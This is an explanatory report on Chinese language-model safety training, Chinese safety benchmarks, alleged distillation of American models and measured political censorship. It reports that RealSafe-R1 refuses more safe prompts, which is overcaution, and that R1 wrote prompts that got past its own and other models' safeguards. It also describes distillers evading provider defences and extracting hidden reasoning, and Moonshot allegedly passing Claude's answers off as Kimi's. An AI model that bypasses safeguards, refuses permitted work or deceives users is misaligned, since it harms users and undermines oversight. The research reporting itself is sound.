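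Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and ran three rounds of training. The first made answers safer. Before the second and third, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training data. The third round mostly made answers more helpful while keeping them safe. Annotators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca's answers on the test set harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. Based on annotators' comparisons, the final model also scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its answers about 89 percent of the time for helpfulness and 80 percent for harmlessness.

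The adjustable penalty also beat the seven fixed weights for cost that the team tried, which ranged from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even moderate weights did worse than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. The tests used a small, early model on single questions, and some test prompts came from the same attacks that supplied the training data.

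A limit on the average also allows some bad answers. If nine answers have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 6, the average is −3 and the model passes, although one answer in ten is harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that the method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy the limit, and replaces the average with a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to questions about images, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model writes, without changing its weights.

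Safe RLHF would suit China's filing tests because it trains a model to stay within a limit, and the tests' pass marks are also limits. A developer could train the cost model on political labels and keep the rest of the method. The companies do not describe doing this in their reports.

### How further training undoes safety

Part of the Peking group later studied why safety training is so easy to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. In their theory, further training damages a model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens roughly a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text.

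To test this, the team fine-tuned three Llama base models in three steps, saving a copy after each. It then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training loss was lower for the later copies in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the loss was 0.167 when the third copy trained on the first copy's answers and 0.235 when the first trained on the third's. Loss is an indirect measure, because an earlier copy's answers may be easier to predict.

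The second experiment is closer to what a user of open weights might do. The team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster at first, before the decline slowed. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining. The results don't show whether political training would wear off as easily, because the team tested safety and positive writing, not politics, and did not follow a model through full-scale pretraining and alignment.

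### Safety training for reasoning models

Open weights also let outsiders add safety training. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) does so for models based on DeepSeek's R1 and compares its 8-billion-parameter version with SafeChain, another attempt of the same kind:

| 8-billion-parameter model | Harmfulness on StrongREJECT (lower is better) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | 0.19 | 90.07 | 40.48 |
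| RealSafe-R1 | 0.00 | 91.73 | 50.57 |

StrongREJECT tests how models respond to harmful requests, here without any tricks added to get around their refusals. RealSafe-R1 was safer than SafeChain and kept more of its mathematical ability, and the paper reports minimal impact on reasoning. But at every model size, RealSafe-R1 refused substantially more safe prompts than the DeepSeek models, as well as more unsafe ones.

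*SafeWork-R1* (2025) makes the stronger claim that safety and general ability can improve together. Its training uses large-scale reinforcement learning in stages, and several verifiers score answers against different principles. The model handles images as well as text, and users can correct it by editing its chain of thought. Safety and ability do not always improve together, however. In Alibaba's Qwen3Guard experiment, safety training lowered a science score by almost five points.

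How much safety training R1 needed is disputed. *DeepSeek-R1* rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, found that R1 answered a substantial share of unsafe prompts harmfully, and reported some evidence that it was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3. R1 could also write prompts that got past its own safeguards and those of small Google and Meta models. The two papers used different tests, and safety scores depend heavily on the test.

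### Chinese test questions

ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 1.63 percent of the time on Safety-Prompts, a Chinese test, but 73.86 percent of the time on *JailBench* (2025), a set of 10,800 questions designed to expose deeper weaknesses.

Safety-Prompts is an early set from Tsinghua University. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, paid people to write nearly 8,900 questions, and paid double for any that drew an unsafe answer. The questions cover eight ordinary kinds of risk, including insults, crime and "sensitive topics", and six kinds of attack, such as asking the model to play a terrorist. An OpenAI model judged the answers. These are some results from the first leaderboard, in percentages of safe answers:

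| Model | Overall | Sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.4 | 90.0 |
| ChatGLM, 130 billion parameters | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| ChatGLM, 6 billion parameters | 96.8 | 93.9 |
| ChatYuan, January 2023 version | 48.9 | 49.4 |
| BLOOM, an international open model | 41.7 | 53.7 |

ChatGLM's lead on sensitive topics is only eight or nine answers. About half of ChatYuan's answers on these topics were unsafe by the test's standard. That score is more telling than ChatGLM's lead because this version of ChatYuan dates from the month before the service went offline.

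*SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023), also led from Tsinghua, tests safety with 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. About 2,000 came from exams, including middle-school tests on morality and law, and ChatGPT drafted about 3,500 more, which people checked. On the Chinese questions, GPT-4 scored highest, at 89.2 percent, and a Chinese version of Llama 2 scored lowest, at 52.9 percent, compared with 36.7 percent for random guessing. The researchers found that these scores correlate with how safely models write, but choosing a safe answer from a list is still easier than writing one without options to choose from.

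*CValues* (2023), from Alibaba and partners, tests responsibility as well as safety, using both human and automatic evaluation. It also includes 145,000 prompts, each with a good and a bad answer, a format that suits reward models and DPO. *Flames* (2023), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, uses questions whose malice is hidden and adds a moral dimension that includes Chinese values such as harmony. People annotated answers from 17 models, and every model did relatively poorly. Safety-Prompts, SafetyBench, CValues and Flames all date from 2023, so their first scores are for models that developers have since replaced.

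### How the datasets treat politics

The Tsinghua researchers included political questions in their tests but did not release most of them. Their second-largest handwritten category was sensitive topics, with 947 questions. When they released 100,000 more prompts, which GPT-3.5 had written from their examples, they left that category out and said they were postponing its release. The history of the CoAI group's *Safety-Prompts* (2023) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists one data upload, in April 2023, followed only by edits to the description.

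SafetyBench excluded sensitive topics because the right answers to political questions might differ between Chinese and English contexts. Even then, the team had to remove questions with highly sensitive keywords before testing Chinese models through their APIs, because the APIs had strict filters. SafetyBench scores therefore do not measure how models answer political questions.

Later datasets follow the regulator's requirements more closely. *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (2024) adapts the English dataset Do-Not-Answer to Chinese conditions and regulations. Its 3,042 questions include risky questions phrased evasively and harmless ones containing alarming words, such as "fat bomb". The harmless questions penalize needless refusals, as the filing tests do. *ChineseSafe* (2024) contains 205,034 examples chosen to match content moderation on the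 Chinese internet.

*CHiSafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks into five areas and 31 categories. The official list has the same numbers, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports for the national standard. The benchmark tests whether models recognize risky content and refuse risky questions. Of these datasets, it is probably the closest public substitute for companies' private question banks, which may be easier or harder.

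Tests with matching risk categories can still define a safe answer differently. Safety-Prompts includes a sample question about whether continued American military aid to Ukraine will intensify the war. Its sample unsafe answer begins "I think it will", because the test treats taking a political side as a risk. BeaverTails also calls for neutrality, whereas the national standard counts undermining national unity as a risk. A balanced account of the case for and against Taiwan's independence could therefore pass as safe in BeaverTails but fail a filing test. One-sided praise of the government could fail in BeaverTails but pass a filing test.

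Values datasets of 2025 and 2026 describe what a model should favour as well as what it should avoid. *C-VARC* (2025) collects rules that express national, societal and personal values. *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) tests choices in realistic dilemmas about 12 values, including patriotism, democracy and harmony, that match the government's list of core socialist values. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini helped build the test. *ABench* (2026) covers 16 core values and identifies distinctively Chinese items by keywords such as "One Country Two Systems", "Whole-Process People's Democracy" and "Lei Feng Spirit", named after a soldier whom the Communist Party holds up as a model of selflessness.

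Such tests may not reflect the values a model shows in other settings. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese models tend to reinforce American values, despite the government's directive. The paper suggests that the models may have inherited these values from mostly English training text and from training methods designed in the United States, and recommends checking the result with other surveys.

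## Evidence that Chinese models were trained on American models' outputs

Chinese models may have absorbed American values from English web text, but they may also have learned directly from American models. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse several leading Chinese developers of distillation, or training on American models' answers without permission. Each accusation involves three claims: that the developer collected the answers, trained on them, and got more capable models as a result. The evidence is strongest for collection and weakest for the gain in capability. Most of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the companies they accuse.

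### Datasets that name their source

Some early Chinese developers said openly that they used OpenAI's models to produce training data. In 2023 the team behind BELLE, a project of the housing platform Beike, built Chinese instruction data using the method of Stanford's Alpaca. They started with a small set of example tasks and used an OpenAI model to generate new ones in the same form, with answers. Fudan University's chatbot MOSS, also from 2023, was trained on conversations written with the help of OpenAI models.

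These projects undoubtedly collected American models' outputs and trained on them. But they were early research models, and their openness provides little evidence about how companies trained their flagship models in 2025 and 2026.

### Models that give the wrong name

In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. Other Chinese models have called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert attributes this to SFT on Claude's answers. Such training also teaches a model the names in its teacher's answers.

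Web text can cause the same mistake. People have posted many ChatGPT conversations online, and a model pretrained on them may learn to answer "ChatGPT" when asked its name. Post-training has to teach it another name, and Zhipu found that a model can forget that name during RLHF. In December 2023, Google's Gemini told some users who wrote in Chinese that it was Baidu's chatbot, and web text is a more likely cause than distillation from Baidu.

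The mistake is therefore weak evidence of distillation. Suppose that 90 percent of models trained on ChatGPT's answers sometimes make it, and so do 60 percent of models exposed to such answers only through web data. Someone who initially put the probability of distillation at 50 percent would then raise it only to 60 percent after seeing the mistake.

Studies of writing style also can't distinguish deliberate training on OpenAI's outputs from accidental training on outputs found in web data. Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported in 2025 that its classifiers attributed most of R1's texts to OpenAI. That year, researchers in China tried to trick models into misstating their identity and measured how closely their answers resembled GPT-4o's. Most of the models showed strong signs of distillation, but Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao did not. ByteDance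 may have avoided OpenAI's outputs, or it may have filtered them out of its web data better than other developers did.

DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although its base model would have taken in AI-generated text already on the web. DeepSeek's experiment with an older Qwen model supports the claim that its method works without such examples, but it can't show what R1 itself learned from. Mahmood nevertheless said in written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026 that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack. He cited a DeepSeek paper's description of using external data, which does not by itself establish that the data came from OpenAI.

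### What the providers' logs record

Providers can see much more than someone who reads only the finished model's answers. Their logs can contain prompts, payment details and network addresses, and can link thousands of accounts to one customer.

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the same House committee a letter, which it released publicly, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Its warning signs include users who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor. Ordinary developers also score answers and generate data, so OpenAI also has to establish who the customer is.

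Anthropic published more detail on 23 February. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven companies:

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
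|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

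The counts cover different periods, so they don't rank the companies by how much they collected overall.

In February Anthropic attributed the campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with "high confidence". It used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has not published the logs, so outsiders can't check these attributions. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation, according to a Reuters report carried by Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

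One of Anthropic's February claims is that DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. If so, an American model helped produce training data for this steering, a subject the Chinese developers' own reports hardly mention. Anthropic gives no examples of the requests or Claude's replies.

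The logs record what customers asked Claude, but Anthropic must usually infer how they used the answers. Sometimes the requests show this directly. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and monitor training runs, and Zhipu had Claude clean up records of Claude's reasoning for use in training. If that is accurate, such requests are much better evidence of training than a count of exchanges. Anthropic also states that Claude's reasoning helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't explain how it knows which models Alibaba used the data for.

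### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026, days after Moonshot announced K3, White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the government would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions within weeks (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). The same article reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded by urging the government to let American companies use the models.

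*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected that the accusation lacked evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Those innovations don't rule out distillation, since a developer can invent a new architecture and still train the model on Claude's answers. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

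Anthropic's September report strengthened the case that Moonshot had collected Claude's outputs. According to the report, Moonshot silently forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar to customers who used its models through certain coding tools.

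However, the report doesn't support the specific claim about Fable 5. The only model it names in Moonshot's case is Opus, a different Claude model. It does describe an abandoned attempt by Zhipu to extract Fable's cyber skills.

The forwarding also makes other evidence harder to interpret. If Kimi's hosted service says its name is "Claude", the answer may have come from Claude itself. Finding out whether Kimi learned the name in training requires testing the downloaded weights.

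On 30 September OpenAI made its own accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The effort began in the first week of July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when over 4,000 users made 16,000 requests. OpenAI called the requests "not necessarily successful". It linked a core group of the operators to Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the operators belonged to one campaign. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence of the connection to Moonshot.

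The peak came more than a week after Moonshot announced K3, so those requests can't explain the abilities K3 had at launch. They could have contributed to a later model.

The Information, an American technology publication, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train DeepSeek's October update of V4.1-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. Nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm the story, as IBTimes UK notes in *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

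### What 150,000 exchanges could supply

The number of exchanges means little without an estimate of how much text they contain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article by Nathan Lambert, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, this gives

$$150{,}000\times 10{,}000=1.5\text{ billion}\quad\text{to}\quad 150{,}000\times 25{,}000=3.75\text{ billion tokens}.$$

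This is probably generous, because a request to grade an answer may produce only a few hundred tokens. How useful such an amount would be depends on the stage of training:

- **Pretraining.** It would add almost nothing. Even DeepSeek's first general chatbot had 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text, over 500 times the higher estimate.
- **SFT.** It could make a real difference. The research group Epoch AI puts R1's SFT data at 6.4 billion tokens, so the exchanges could have supplied between a quarter and three-fifths as much. They would be more than enough for a cold start, for which R1 needed only thousands of examples.
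- **Reinforcement learning.** Claude could have graded answers, but only for a short time. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, or 512 answers. At one exchange per answer, 150,000 exchanges would last about 293 of its 10,400 steps.

Interconnects expected the effect on DeepSeek's V4 to be negligible and thought a small team had probably been experimenting. Moonshot and MiniMax had collected far more exchanges, which come to about 150 to 400 billion tokens on the same assumption. Interconnects said that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

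*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the larger estimate to all three companies. It concludes that, even divided among them, the data would exceed R1's SFT set "by orders of magnitude". An equal division would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's set. But the companies' shares were far from equal, and DeepSeek's was smaller than R1's set.

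The September figure for DeepSeek, 12.1 million exchanges, would amount to 121 to 303 billion tokens at the same length. Much of that may be repetition, because a coding tool resends the earlier conversation with each request. But even if only a tenth was usable, DeepSeek would have had about 12 to 30 billion tokens, more than R1's entire SFT set.

### How much ability the data added

Nobody outside the companies can directly measure the gain from distillation. As CNAS explains, researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and they have neither the data nor the Chinese developer's starting model. A large model would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

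Experiments on small models have given conflicting results. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that increasing imitation data to 150 million tokens did little to improve a 13-billion-parameter model's underlying abilities. DeepSeek's small models, however, improved a great deal after training on R1's answers. One likely reason is that DeepSeek's examples included long chains of thought, while the Berkeley models mostly imitated ordinary chatbot answers. That would also explain why companies try so hard to extract hidden reasoning.

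Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but its September report gives no figures. CNAS argues that well-funded companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. That argument supports some benefit, but even a modest gain could justify the cost, because API access is cheap compared with a large cluster of processors.

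Bought answers also have limits. Interconnects notes that training on text from some teacher models unexpectedly makes a student model worse. In reinforcement learning, the student has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computation. A developer also can't use on-policy distillation in the form Baidu and DeepSeek describe, because American APIs don't provide the full set of probabilities it needs.

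Tighter defences may eventually provide a rough test of whether Chinese developers need Claude's outputs. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. If Chinese models keep improving at the same rate, Claude's outputs were probably not essential. But developers may have turned to OpenAI instead, as the report about Astra claims, and they can still use data they collected earlier. Interconnected, a commentary site, expects that losing access would set back companies that rely on distillation only temporarily, and would hurt large technology groups less than independent companies.

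### Terms of service, law and scientific credit

Distillation is standard practice when a developer uses its own models or has permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a debate over the line between fraud and normal industry practice.

The clearest charge is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms generally prohibit customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Clauses like OpenAI's are old and rarely enforced. According to Interconnects, American academics worried about them in 2022 and 2023, but providers took no action against small model builders.

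Whether the companies broke the law depends on what each of them did. Anthropic alleges that the proxy services they used to reach Claude relied on stolen payment cards and API keys, which could be criminal regardless of what the customer did with the answers. Sending customers' private data to another company without telling them may violate privacy law. Copying the answers is harder to call theft, because American copyright generally protects only work with a human author. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, that would direct the government to identify and punish such campaigns.

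The accusers also have a political interest in the answer. In its February post, Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and uses this claim to defend the chip export controls it has long supported. Evidence that the companies collected Claude's outputs doesn't establish that their progress depends on American models to that extent.

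Scientific credit for an algorithm is separate from credit for a finished model's score. DeepSeek devised GRPO and published it in enough detail for others to test, and Meta's researchers tested MiniMax's CISPO on their own models and data. Nothing that either company took from Claude changes those results. But if a developer attributes a model's score to its algorithm and leaves out that the training data came from Claude, readers will give the algorithm too much credit.

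## Political censorship measured in services and APIs

Researchers have measured political censorship in Chinese chatbots by questioning models through APIs and by recording what happens on the companies' websites. Both methods show that Chinese models and services withhold political information. The measured rates vary widely, partly because the studies count different things as censorship.

### How often the models refuse

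In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, though they could not always get that many from Ernie Bot. They counted a response as a refusal if it was at most 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

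When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

Regulation is not the only possible cause. Censors have been deleting reports of protests from the Chinese internet for decades, so a model trained on Chinese text may know little about them. If this were the whole explanation, a Chinese model should behave much more like an American one when the question is in English. All the models did refuse less in English, but language made much less difference than where the developer was based. (Ernie Bot took part only in Chinese.)

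Chinese models might also refuse more often because they are less capable or more cautious in general. To test this, Pan and Xu separately analyzed 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that users can look up on Baidu's censored search engine. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap with the American models shrank. This suggests that political content triggers the refusals, but it doesn't fully rule out gaps in knowledge, because Chinese websites also carry more information about permitted subjects. The list of refusal phrases includes "I do not know", so an answer from a model that lacked the information could count as a refusal.

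The ChatGLM result suggests that the Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023, made Chinese models more restrictive. The version tested came out before then, and it refused least and gave the longest answers of the four. American models released before and after that date differed little. But ChatGLM is only one model, and its developer's academic origins may also have made it more open. The later Chinese models came from other companies, so the comparison mixes the effect of the date with differences between developers. Comparing versions of ChatGLM from before and after August 2023 would be a fairer test.

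### Filters around the model

Ablove and colleagues studied the traffic between browser and server on five websites. They asked each site 80 questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated each question five times. The table gives the percentage of questions that a filter blocked at least once.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
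| Baidu-Chat | 74 | 76 | 83 |
| Kimi | 46 | 49 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 35 | 38 | 38 |
| Qwen | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Doubao | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The filters act at three points:

- **Input.** The service rejects the question before the model writes anything. These blocks were very consistent. Qwen's filter stopped 33 of the 240 questions, and it stopped each of them in all five runs. Four of the services blocked questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June.
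- **Search.** The service looks for web pages and then stops. Kimi did this 121 times, after the links had already reached the user's computer. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before sending any results.
- **Output.** The model begins or even completes an answer, and the service withdraws it. These blocks were much less regular. Of 349 questions blocked this way, counting each service and language separately, only 29 met the same block in all five runs. The model words its answer differently each time, so the text does not always set off the filter.

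Answers withdrawn after generation are the clearest evidence that a filter is separate from the model. In one case, a user asked Qwen who leads China. The model wrote a neutral reply naming Xi Jinping, and the website replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. Qwen's training had not stopped it from answering, so another part of the service must have censored the reply. At DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, the network traffic contained error codes that identified the filter. Doubao instead displayed a block as if the model had declined, so a researcher who copied only the visible text would have attributed the refusal to the model.

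DeepSeek's filter also seems to react to what the model finds online. Excluding questions blocked at input, DeepSeek answered 88 percent of the time when it skipped the web search and 22 percent when it completed one. The search results included foreign sources such as the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, which may have put forbidden facts into the answer. DeepSeek may also have searched more often when a question was sensitive.

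By comparison, the models themselves rarely refused. Ablove and colleagues list 57 refusals in about 6,000 responses, 36 of them from DeepSeek. Questions that drew a refusal did so in only three of five runs on average. The count includes only refusals that use a few fixed phrases, so it leaves out answers that avoid the subject more subtly.

The researchers saw similar blocking when testing from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so these filters also affect users abroad. They did not report tests from mainland China, where the services might behave differently. During the CAC's 2025 campaign, companies such as 360 made their blocking of politically sensitive content more accurate, according to an official report that Pan and Xu cite.

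### The same request in three places

A model that refuses to help organize a protest in Wuhan may be avoiding Chinese politics, or it may refuse to help with protests anywhere. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations by changing only the places and government named in each request. A request about the minimum wage, for example, named Guangzhou and Wuhan in one version, Lyon and Marseille in another, and the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale in a third. All the requests described lawful, nonviolent activity.

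| English requests refused (%) | China | Foreign country | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Changing the setting of a request from a foreign country to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. The task was otherwise identical, so general caution can't explain the increase. Kimi gave a plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but refused to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. The increase ranged from 38 points for Doubao, which also refused most foreign requests, to 79 for DeepSeek.

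American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, although the effect was much stronger in models trained under Chinese rules. Some of the American models' refusals may stem from the danger a user would face in organizing a protest there.

Liu and colleagues also compared requests for help organizing other people, for instance for a strike or a petition, with requests for help with research or an opinion piece that the user would write alone. The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of the first kind and 32.6 percent of the second, a difference of 27 points. The refusal rate was only 15 points higher for users who opposed the government than for those who supported it. Even among supporters, it rose from 24 to 54 percent when they wanted to organize others. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts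 that could lead to collective action.

The effect of collective action varied widely between models. It was 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but −2 for DeepSeek. The models also refused somewhat more often to help organize nonpolitical events, such as a book drive, than to help with solitary tasks on the same subject. Subtracting this difference from the average effect leaves about 19 points specific to political organizing. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only four models.

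The Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests to write criticism that included no call for collective action, so their restrictions reach well beyond such calls. They could generally tell the two apart. When asked to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek correctly labelled 95 percent of the requests for criticism only as not mobilizing anyone. Doubao often refused even to classify requests about organizing in China.

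The same paper's general comparison of Chinese and American models is much weaker evidence. It used 58 requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as rigging an election, and 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 88.8 percent of the political requests and all of the others. The American models refused 64.7 and 94.3 percent. The gap between the two groups was therefore larger for political requests by

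$$(88.8-64.7)-(100.0-94.3)=18.4\text{ points}.$$

This difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.243$). Randomly shuffling the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models would give a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The difference disappears when GPT-4o and Gemini are left out. Most developers would want a model to refuse to help rig an election, so a high refusal rate on these requests is not in itself a sign of censorship.

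### Censorship without a refusal

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) defines "hard" censorship as explicit political refusal and "soft" censorship as omission or selective framing. It measures only the hard kind, which is easier to count. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, makes a similar distinction and finds both kinds.

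Pan and Xu tried to capture some of the soft kind by counting answers that missed the essential facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 percent of the time. Baichuan and ChatGLM did so about 8 percent of the time, which is within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent. The false answers followed three patterns:

- **Disputing the question.** Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China described him that way.
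- **Leaving out the main point.** An answer about internet censorship spoke of lawful management and a clean online space, without mentioning the Great Firewall.
- **Inventing facts.** One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

The last example could be an ordinary hallucination, since a model trained on little text about Liu may guess. The first two repeat official language and are more likely to have been steered. Such steering can be inconsistent. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in Simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his post. One answer denied that he had been dismissed and described a normal rotation of officials, while the other four acknowledged the dismissal.

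Language affects the form that censorship takes. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the models deflected in 23 percent of their political answers, for instance by giving heavily qualified help, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only explicit refusals, the effect of naming China was 18 points in Chinese and 62 in English. Counting the qualified answers as well raised the Chinese figure to 32 points, while the effect of collective action stayed close to 30 under both definitions. Two AI reviewers coded the Chinese answers, and the researchers still describe that coding as preliminary.

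Official language can also replace an answer about another country. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, material about China displaced much or all of the answer in 24 percent of English responses and 59 percent of Mandarin ones. Answers about food and geography were mostly unaffected, except those about Taiwan, where even a question about cuisine could prompt a statement that the island belongs to China.

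This spillover could help explain why naming China mattered less in the Chinese version of the matched experiment. If a Chinese prompt makes a model more guarded about every country, the difference between China and other countries shrinks. The two studies used different requests, so the link is uncertain. The CEIAS percentages are also rougher because Claude scored the answers, each question ran once per language, and the requests went through OpenRouter, an intermediary whose providers may add their own instructions to a model.

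### Why the studies disagree

The results for DeepSeek show how much depends on the test:

| Study | Access and language | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | API, Chinese | Short reply with a refusal phrase | About 36% of responses |
| Ablove and colleagues | Website, Simplified Chinese | Filter block in at least one of five runs | 38% of questions |
| Liu and colleagues | API, English | Open refusal to help | 90% of requests about China, 11% about foreign countries |
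| CEIAS | OpenRouter, Mandarin | Material about China displacing the answer | 75% of answers on the ten most affected topics |

The first two figures measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. The 38 percent is the share of questions blocked at least once, and it excludes refusals by the model itself. Across individual runs in all three forms of language, the block rate was about 19 percent.

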